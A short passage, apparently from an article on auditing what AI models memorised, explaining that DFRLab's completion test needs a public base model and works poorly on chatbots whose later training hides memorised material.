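Outsiders can't easily fill the gap by testing finished chatbots. DFRLab's completion test needs a base model, and few large ones are public. The test doesn't work well on chatbots because their later training hides much of what the model memorised.
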